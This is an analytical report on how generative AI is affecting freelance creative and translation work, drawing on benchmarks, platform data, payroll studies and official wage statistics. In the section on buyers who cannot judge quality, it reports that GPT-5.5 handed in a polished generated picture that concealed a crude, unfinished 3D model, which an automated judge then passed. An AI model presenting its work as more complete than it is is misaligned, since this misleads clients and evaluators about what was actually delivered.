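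| What counts as a success | As good as the professional's work, or better | Acceptable to a client and as good as the professional's work |
| Best score in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5's score in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Highest score found in 2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models have appeared since. The launch page for one of them, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on an adapted version of the test and took about half as many steps per task.

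GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks but completed only one in 16 freelance projects acceptably. Project length does not seem to explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The kind of work matters more. Many of the freelance projects call for video, 3D models or several files that must match, and the earlier models often delivered incomplete work. The few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio, image generation (such as logos and advertisements), report writing and data collection. The overall score therefore probably understates how well AI does at copywriting and simple illustration.

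GDPval may also overstate the software's ability because its instructions are detailed. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5's results got worse. Clients often send freelancers vague requests, and finding out what the client wants is part of the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole profession's work.

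Professionals do better than AI on complicated projects and, at least in 2025, in literary translation. For short, clearly specified texts, the gap has become small or has disappeared. But clients who switched in 2023 were using much weaker software, and translators began losing work to Google's systems in the 2010s.

### Work that is good enough for the price

A client can come out ahead with worse text if its faults cost less than the money it saves. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a product page, and an AI version costs $50 but brings in only 60% as much income. The AI version is the better choice if the freelancer's page would bring in less than $1,125, because the client would then lose less income than the $450 saved. If the page would bring in more than that, the client does better to hire the freelancer.

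| What the freelancer's page brings in | Gain with the freelancer | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | −$200 | $130 |
| $800 | $300 | $430 |
| $1,125 | $625 | $625 |
| $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,150 |

The client with the $800 page gains $130 by switching to work that is clearly worse. The client with the $300 page would never have hired anyone, so AI adds a page without taking a job. In general, if the AI version is worth a share q of the human one, the client does better with AI whenever the human page is worth less than

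$450 / (1 − q)

At 60% the limit is $1,125, and at 90% it is $4,500. The client's own time adds to the cost. If a manager spends two hours at $60 an hour on prompts and corrections, the AI version costs $170 in total, and the limit at 60% falls to $825.

GDPval supports this explanation. GPT-5 lost to the professional on about 61% of tasks, but other experts who reviewed those losses rated only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the professional's work. By that measure, about 82% of GPT-5's results were good enough to use.

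Surveys of creative workers describe the same behavior. Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that some clients now make their own social media posts and tolerate "AI mid" (acceptable but unremarkable) work, while demand for major advertisements has held steady. Adobe sells AI tools and prefers to call the change redistribution, but the pattern fits what Upwork told investors in early 2026. According to Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), Upwork said AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. Huxiu also reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects.

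In platform data, Hui and colleagues found that top-rated freelancers lost more work than others in exposed occupations. This fits less well with the idea that clients used AI only where quality mattered little, since the best freelancers should then have been safest. Top-rated freelancers may have earned much of their income from ordinary jobs, or clients may have been unable to tell how much quality they were giving up.

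If clients switch to AI mainly because its work is adequate, they will use it for more valuable pages as its quality rises, and professionals will find fewer faults in the work that replaces theirs.

### Buyers who cannot judge the work

A company that orders a Czech translation usually employs nobody who reads Czech, so it can check the price and delivery date but can't easily check the translation. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a similar problem can lower quality in the market for secondhand cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling and the average car on sale gets worse. The framework knitters made a similar complaint about cut-up stockings, whose flaws customers could see only after wearing them.

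In a modern example from the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom for an architecture project. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built to save evaluators' time made the same kind of mistake. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%, apparently because it could not use the specialist software well enough to inspect the files.

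Buyers who can't judge quality have little reason to pay for it. That would explain why Siddiq and Zhang found that price became a better predictor of hiring on Upwork and credentials a worse one. But many buyers can judge quality. Publishers employ editors, and a marketing manager who commissions website copy can read it and count the orders it brings in. Repeat clients also learn from complaints, unless the people harmed by a bad translation never tell them.

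The fiction test complicates this explanation. If ordinary readers like AI passages as much as human ones, a publisher that uses AI for its magazine stories may be judging its customers correctly. The trained writers did prefer the human passages, but that matters to the publisher only if it affects sales.

When clients cannot judge quality, they see only that the software is cheaper, so professionals can lose work to it before it is good. Later improvements in the software would then change buying decisions very little, because clients would not notice them either. Certificates, signed translations or legal liability would help human workers more than proof that their work is better, because they let a client who cannot judge the work rely on someone who can.

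### Rare mistakes

A good average can hide a few results that do serious harm. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade how bad GPT-5's losing results were, and about 3% of them would have been catastrophic in real use, such as insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of the comparisons, roughly one result in 55 was catastrophic. GDPval's main score counts a catastrophic result and a slightly dull report as the same loss.

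A client who orders ten such texts has about a five in six chance of seeing no catastrophic result, and would then reasonably conclude that the software works. A professional who checks hundreds of drafts will see several catastrophic ones, and may be baffled that anyone uses the software.

The client may still be right to take the risk. A professional's time on a GDPval task cost $361 on average, while the computing for GPT-5 cost less than a dollar, so a client who skips all checking saves about $360 a task. If one task in 55 ends in disaster, the client still saves money overall as long as the average disaster costs less than about $20,000, leaving aside ordinary differences in quality. Few mistakes in a blog post cost that much, but one in a drug leaflet can cost far more.

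People also make serious mistakes, and the GDPval cost comparison leaves out both theirs and the AI's. Without a matching rate for professionals, the AI's rate of one in 55 shows that checking is useful, but not that human work is safer. That rate also comes from a 2025 model. Better models probably make fewer serious mistakes, but clients who seldom see one tend to check less, so the number that reaches readers may fall more slowly than the number in the drafts. Human work would last longest where one mistake costs thousands of times the fee.

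### Who pays for the checking

Careful checking takes away much of the saving, and GDPval's figures show how much. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to review an AI result, worth $86 at typical wages. If the result is not good enough, the professional has to do the task after all. With w as the share of results that are good enough, the expected cost per task is

model cost + $86 + (1 − w) × $361

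At GPT-5's success rate of 39%, this comes to about $307, 15% less than the $361. That is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation. Checking costs $86 whether the result is good or not, so the model has to succeed on about 24% of tasks to break even. GPT-4o succeeded on 12.5%, so using it would have raised the client's costs.

A client who halved the reviewer's pay would save another $43 per task, nearly as much as the $54 saved by using GPT-5. Translation agencies have done something similar with post-editing, the correction of machine translations. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that agencies pay half as much for this harder work. Some of the apparent saving from AI is then unpaid work by the person correcting its output.

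Workers do not always bear the burden of poor drafts. D&AD, a British association for designers and advertisers, surveyed 197 creative leaders for its *AI & Creativity Report 2026* and found that 70% of agencies had not changed their prices although AI had made the work faster. An agency that charges the same for faster work should gain, but D&AD concludes that clients received the benefit. That could be true if clients now get more work, or get it sooner, for the same fee.

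The calculation probably overstates the cost of checking, because the reviewers were seeing each task for the first time and a regular checker would be faster. It also assumes that a failed result is useless, though a professional could often repair it.

At GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9%, the expected cost would fall to about $141 if review took the same time and running the model cost similarly little. Checking would make up three fifths of that. Better software makes each draft quicker to correct, so a checker on a fixed piece rate could earn more per hour for a while. But checking also becomes the largest cost left to cut, which gives clients a reason to lower the rate or drop the check. Some translation clients have already dropped it.

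### The drafts that professionals see

Professionals may also judge AI by an unusually bad sample of its work. Suppose a company generates 100 product descriptions and 20 of them are poor. Its staff notice 15 of the poor ones and send them to a copyeditor, together with 10 good ones they are unsure about. They publish the other 75 directly. Of the drafts the copyeditor sees, 60% are poor, compared with 20% of all the drafts.

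Something like this happens to the freelancers in Rajpal's interviews, whose clients call them after noticing that an AI text sounds wrong. It applies less to translators, since an agency that has moved to post-editing usually sends them every sentence. It can't explain the gap in blind tests, where judges see the same tasks done by both AI and professionals.

Clients may also be getting worse results than the models can produce. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours on a project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. It allowed $50 of computing per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, compared with the $200 the median freelancer had charged. A client who types one request into a chatbot and forwards the answer will get something much worse, and an illustrator or editor who has to repair it is right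 to call it poor.

If clients mostly send professionals the AI work that went wrong, professionals' opinion of AI will stay low however much it improves, even as they get fewer jobs fixing it. Trade surveys of members' views on the quality of AI work would then be a poor guide to how many of them it will replace.

### Professionals' own interest in finding faults

Professionals whose income depends on human work have a reason to dislike AI work. They are also trained to notice things that buyers do not care about, such as inconsistent hyphenation or a stale metaphor. In GDPval, where the judges did not know which work was human, two experts agreed on the better result only 71% of the time. When new experts reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost, they thought its work was better in about 23% of them. A single professional's verdict that AI work is worse is therefore weak evidence, even when the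 professional is being fair.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed the trained writers in the fiction study after the test. Some were shaken to learn that they had chosen AI passages, and began to doubt their idea of good writing. They had evidently judged honestly, and the AI passages no longer had the faults they expected from a chatbot. The gap between professional and AI writing had narrowed quickly. In an earlier study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, published in 2024, stories by professional writers passed three to ten times as many tests of creativity as stories by chatbots.

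Self-interest can't fully explain why professionals judge AI's work unfavorably. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators took the client's position and weren't competing for the projects, but they still rejected about 84% of Claude Fable 5's work. Creative workers don't all condemn AI, either. In Adobe's survey, 84.8% of American creative professionals felt positively about AI's effect on brainstorming, although 46.2% were likely to call AI a threat to their profession. Companies that publish favorable results have interests too. For example, OpenAI created GDPval and sells models that score well on it.

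If professionals complained about quality mainly out of self-interest, they would keep complaining in surveys after the faults no longer showed up in blind tests. Trained writers already no longer prefer human work when they judge imitations of a famous author's style that are a page or two long. But for complete freelance projects with several files, people with no stake in the outcome still usually judge the professional's work to be better.

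## Payroll and official statistics set against earlier episodes, 2025 and 2026

Employers have the same reason as freelancers' clients to accept AI work that is merely adequate, but they usually act more slowly. By 2026 economists had enough payroll and government data to look for job losses among employees, and they found no general loss. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fallen well behind other young workers, though gaps of similar size opened around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Official figures on translators, writers, editors and artists changed much less than the number of jobs on freelance platforms.

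### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups using the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

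Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Employment in the most exposed group grew more slowly, by about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three groups it rose by about 10%. If both started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110, and

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

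Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% is not the share of jobs that disappeared. Employment fell 11% in the two most exposed groups, which held about 57% of these young workers in November 2022, and rose 10% in the rest, leaving their total employment about 2% lower.

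The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment trends therefore differed greatly by age within an occupation, but they also differed between occupations. About 30% of the most exposed occupations added young workers, compared with 60% of the least exposed.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both exposed and unexposed occupations, but after 2022 hiring slowed more in the exposed ones. Slower hiring shrinks an age group even without dismissals, because workers grow too old to be counted in it. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may also be affecting the wider American job market through slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

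Base pay changed about as much in exposed occupations as in others. The ADP base pay data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs, so they could have missed pay cuts there. Employers also seldom cut salaries outright. The dial telephone likewise cut operators' jobs without clearly lowering young women's wages.

### Substitution and experience

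Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the way people use AI matters. Anthropic classifies conversations with its chatbot Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. AI probably substitutes for workers where users mostly hand over tasks, and complements them where users work with it.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher in how much work people handed over to Claude. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30. For those over 40 it was less than 1 point and could have been chance. Workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations where people used Claude as a partner.

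One possible explanation is that new employees know mostly what they learned from books and courses, which AI developers could also use to train their models. Experienced employees know how particular clients and colleagues behave, and little of that is written down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but the pattern was not statistically significant after they controlled for how many workers in each occupation had degrees.

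Freelancers seem to have lost work in a different pattern from employees, since the top-rated freelancers on Upwork lost more than others. An experienced employee usually has duties besides producing text and is expensive to dismiss, whereas a client can replace an experienced freelancer as easily as a new one and saves more by doing so. The payroll study therefore can't show whether experience protects the freelance majority of writers and illustrators. It also provides little evidence about employees in the four trades, because exposed occupations such as software development and customer service are much larger.

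### Degrees, the pandemic and the limits of the payroll sample

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap as an early warning and do not claim that AI caused it. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates. Accounting for remote work reduces it only slightly.

Allowing for education makes a much bigger difference. The gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when the comparison is between occupations with similar shares of graduates. In the sample that begins in 2021, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so comparing occupations by exposure largely means comparing graduate with nongraduate jobs. If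 employers had become less willing to hire young graduates for some other reason, such as the pandemic's damage to their education, the result would look much the same.

But AI may hurt young graduates because it can do what they learned at college. In that case, when the researchers control for education, they remove part of the effect they want to measure. They treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which is reasonable, but it means the true effect of AI could be half the headline figure or less.

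The pandemic also complicates the timing. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points up to mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, roughly by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 points came over more than three years after that, when a return to normal should already have ended.

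ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, the equivalent gap among the youngest workers was only about 2 points in 2024 and could have been zero. The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sources differ mainly on education, health care and public administration, and that part of the difference comes from recent Census revisions. The difference between the sources is still the main reason to doubt that the 19% figure holds for the whole country.

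Studies of new graduates have had mixed results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates with the most exposed majors, partly because they went into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees.

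Both findings can be true, because a graduate who wanted to write for a magazine but works in a café is not counted as unemployed. When American cities switched to dial telephones, young women's employment also held up, but more of them became waitresses.

### The same gap around the recessions of 2001 and 2008

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked whether such a gap could arise without AI. They used Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government figures on private employment by industry and state that cover two earlier recessions. They applied today's exposure scores to the industries of those years, before chatbots were in use.

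Their measure is a triple difference, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. They take the change in employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries and subtract the change for the same age group in other industries. They then calculate the same difference for workers aged 35 to 44 and subtract it from the first. This last step removes anything that affected young and older workers in exposed industries equally, such as a slump in advertising.

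The table gives changes in the logarithm of employment, which are close to percentage changes when small. The last column compares the final quarter of 2025 with the average for the year to September 2022.

| Change in log employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
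| Young workers, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older workers, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older workers, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

In the latest period, young workers in exposed industries fell 0.225 behind other young workers, and older workers in exposed industries fell 0.047 behind other older workers. The triple difference is

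−0.225 − (−0.047) = −0.178

or about 16%. The margins of error on the three triple differences are much larger than the gaps between them, so they are indistinguishable in size.

This weakens the case that the recent gap must come from AI. Firms that are unsure about the future tend to keep their staff and stop recruiting, which hurts people just out of college most. American firms have hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022, so new entrants may have faced something like a recession while most existing workers kept their jobs.

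However, there was no recession in this period. In the two earlier episodes, exposed industries also cut older workers, but this time their number held steady or grew slightly. Meng and Chen also calculated the triple difference for 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008 recession. Nearly all the results lay between −0.084 and +0.083, so −0.178 is very unusual outside a downturn. AI could explain why young workers are doing as badly as in a recession, but Meng and Chen could not rule out higher interest rates as the cause.

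When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the AI-exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, about 12% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The gap may therefore be common to whole sectors, such as finance or information, rather than specific to the industries that AI can affect.

They also checked the household survey, which records occupations. The triple difference there was −0.127 for July 2025 to September 2026, but it shrank to −0.020, indistinguishable from zero, when they gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight. In that survey, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations hardly changed, while the number in other occupations grew by about 8%.

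### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

American payroll data do not record which firms use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could find this out for Denmark because Statistics Denmark can survey almost anyone there and link the answers to official records of pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, which included journalists and marketing professionals but not translators, illustrators or copyeditors.

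One study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, it found no effect on average earnings or hours and ruled out any larger than 2%. This held even for daily users, and in each of the 11 occupations. The work itself changed more. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use.

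As in the United States, young Danes in exposed occupations had fallen behind. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not hire fewer young people than other workplaces. If AI had caused the weaker hiring, the firms using it should have cut hiring most.

This reasoning could fail in several ways. If companies start writing their own press releases with ChatGPT, marketing agencies lose orders whether or not their own staff use chatbots, and a comparison between agencies that adopted AI and agencies that did not shows no difference. Firms may also stop hiring because they expect to use AI later, and the firms that adopt early may be those already growing. According to Meng and Chen, American research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find slower junior hiring in firms that adopted AI. The Danish records end in December 2024 and leave out freelancers, so they are better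 evidence that chatbots had not hurt salaried journalists by then than that chatbots won't hurt them later.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to rate the exposure of 9.4 million American job advertisements, meaning how much of the work in each job AI could speed up. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 to mid-2025, about half of the reduction came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed kinds of jobs, and about two fifths from employers rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. Advertisements for senior jobs changed earlier than those for junior ones, so the reduction was not just a cut in hiring beginners.

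### The mix of occupations and the limits of null results

The Budget Lab at Yale University measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the American job market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and compared this with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, written by members of the team, the mix changed only slightly faster this time, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed about the same, and the share of unemployed people coming from such jobs did not rise.

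The researchers acknowledge that their method could miss "a small fire starting on the stove" and would clearly detect only a house burning down. The official categories that contain writers, translators, copyeditors and illustrators had about 373,000 jobs in 2025, in an economy that employs roughly 160 million people. They are a far smaller part of the economy than handloom weaving was in Britain. If all those jobs vanished and everyone found work elsewhere, the mix of occupations would change by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

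Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how many jobs would have been lost if employers had turned all the time saved by generative AI into a smaller workforce, and whether household-survey data could have detected the loss. American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and they estimated that each hour of use saved about 22 minutes.

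If employers had cut staff by the full amount of time AI saved, an occupation that spends 10% more of its hours using AI than another would now have about 3.6% lower employment relative to the other. Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with an explicit margin of error and found that it rules out only falls larger than about 3.9%. The data are therefore consistent both with no job losses and with employers having turned all the saved time into job cuts.

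The calculation assumes that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. Its main point does not depend on fine details, because the effect to detect was still small. Workers saved only about 2% of all working hours, so turning all of that time into job cuts would have eliminated about 2% of jobs. A trade in which people use AI for half of their work could lose a far larger share of its jobs without noticeably changing the national figures.

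### Official pay and employment in the four trades

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly median wage for each occupation covers only employees. Consumer prices rose by about 10% between May 2022 and May 2025.

| Official category | Median pay, May 2022 | Median pay, May 2025 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | $53,640 | $60,170 | +12% | +2% |
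| Editors | $73,080 | $77,920 | +7% | −3% |
| Writers and authors | $73,150 | $76,910 | +5% | −4% |
| Craft and fine artists | $53,140 | $55,290 | +4% | −5% |

Editors, writers and artists lost a little purchasing power. Translators did best, although their work on freelance platforms fell sharply and agencies cut their piece rates by half or more. Their category did well largely because it includes interpreters, who work in person in hospitals, schools and courts. Court interpreters in several states went on strike in 2023 and some won raises, according to the language-industry news site Slator. If employers dismissed translators and kept interpreters, the median would also increasingly reflect interpreters' pay. The May 2025 medians still include some responses from before AI was widely used at work.

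Translators also show how much a count of employees can miss. The Bureau counted about 78,300 jobs for translators and interpreters in 2023, nearly a third of them (32%) held by self-employed people, as Slator reports. By 2025 there were 73,900 jobs, and the self-employed share was 28%. The numbers behind those shares are:

| Translators and interpreters | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 53,200 | about 53,200 |
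| Self-employed | about 25,100 | about 20,700 |
| Total | 78,300 | 73,900 |

Almost all of the fall of 4,400 was among the self-employed, whose number dropped by about 17%, while the number of employees did not change. We would expect this pattern if AI mainly took freelance translation work. But the evidence is weak, because the household survey behind the self-employed figures includes few translators, and chance could account for much of a change this size. The count of employees is more reliable, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives a similar count of 51,560.

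Some freelancers may also have kept their title but lost most of their work, and these figures would still include them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 2% growth in the occupation over the next decade, less than the average for all jobs.

### Translators' share of American jobs since 2010

The Financial Times looked at a longer series for American translators and interpreters who are employees. Their number rose steeply until around 2010, when Google Translate was spreading, and then almost stopped growing. Translators' pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked at about the same time. Their number has fallen markedly in the last five years, and their share of all American jobs is almost 20% below its peak.

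A 20% fall in translators' share of employment means a smaller fall in their number, because total employment grew. If total employment has risen by 8% since the peak, for example, there are about 14% fewer translators. The Bureau's figures for 2023 to 2025 show no fall in employees, so either most of the drop came before 2023 or the newspaper used a different survey. If most of it came before 2023, ChatGPT cannot have caused it, though older translation software could have.

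The newspaper also reports that translators now typically earn less than the average for the whole economy, and that this is the first time they have consistently done so. The comparison must use a mean, which high earners pull up, or other data, because the Bureau's median for all American workers was $49,500 in May 2024, well below the median for translators. The long decline in translators' relative pay is more informative than the point at which it fell below the average. The decline fits Frey and Llanos-Paredes's finding that free translation software slowed the growth of translators' jobs long before chatbots existed.

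### Media, film and publishing jobs

Politano counts jobs by industry, so the total of more than 200,000 American creative jobs lost in four years includes accountants and camera operators as well as writers and artists. Film, television and sound recording account for nearly half of those losses. The film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of its jobs. Written publishing lost more than 70,000.

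Politano's evidence for AI's involvement is that every digital part of the arts lost jobs while live entertainment kept growing. But another possible cause Politano lists would produce the same split: people now spend more time on videos by social media creators, which compete with television and magazines but not with concerts. Hollywood companies have also merged and moved production abroad. Film jobs began to disappear quickly about three years ago, when video generators were still too crude to replace a film crew, so AI probably did not start that decline.

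Publishing matters more for writers, copyeditors and illustrators, but its decline began long before generative AI. Graphic design is a better test because its employment was stable until the recent fall. But Politano's figures can't show how much of that fall was due to AI and how much to cuts in marketing budgets.

### Signs of stable demand for artists

Adobe reports that American job advertisements for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. This is weak evidence against a collapse in demand, because Adobe changed its source between the two counts. It took the first from the job board Indeed and two websites for designers, and the second from the data company Revelio Labs, after Indeed changed its policy. The sources differ in size and in how many advertisements count as creative, so the switch could easily account for the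 difference of 800. Both counts also leave out most commissions, since clients seldom advertise them as jobs.

The share of these advertisements that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%, though the change of source may have exaggerated the rise. In April 2026, about 85% still did not ask for AI skills.

*AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article by Makridis for the polling company Gallup, provides better evidence of stable demand. It summarizes a study that compared artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Exposure scores ranged from about 0.70 for composers and music directors to 0.04 for dancers. From 2017 to 2024, earnings followed much the same path in the more exposed occupations as in the less exposed ones. Some exposed occupations had modestly weaker job growth in 2023.

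Part of the study used the American Community Survey, which includes freelancers. In that survey, artists in more exposed occupations earned slightly more in 2023, but the gain faded in 2024. Their hours rose more clearly from 2022 and stayed higher. Longer hours for about the same money mean lower hourly earnings, which would fit falling prices for each piece of work. Longer hours can also mean that more work was available, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

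The comparison is weakest for illustrators, because the scores don't account for image generators. Craft artists, whom the Bureau groups with illustrators, score only about 0.27. If the study scored illustrators similarly, it counted them among the artists whom AI hardly affects. Any income they lost to image generators would then have lowered the comparison group's earnings and made the exposed artists look better off.
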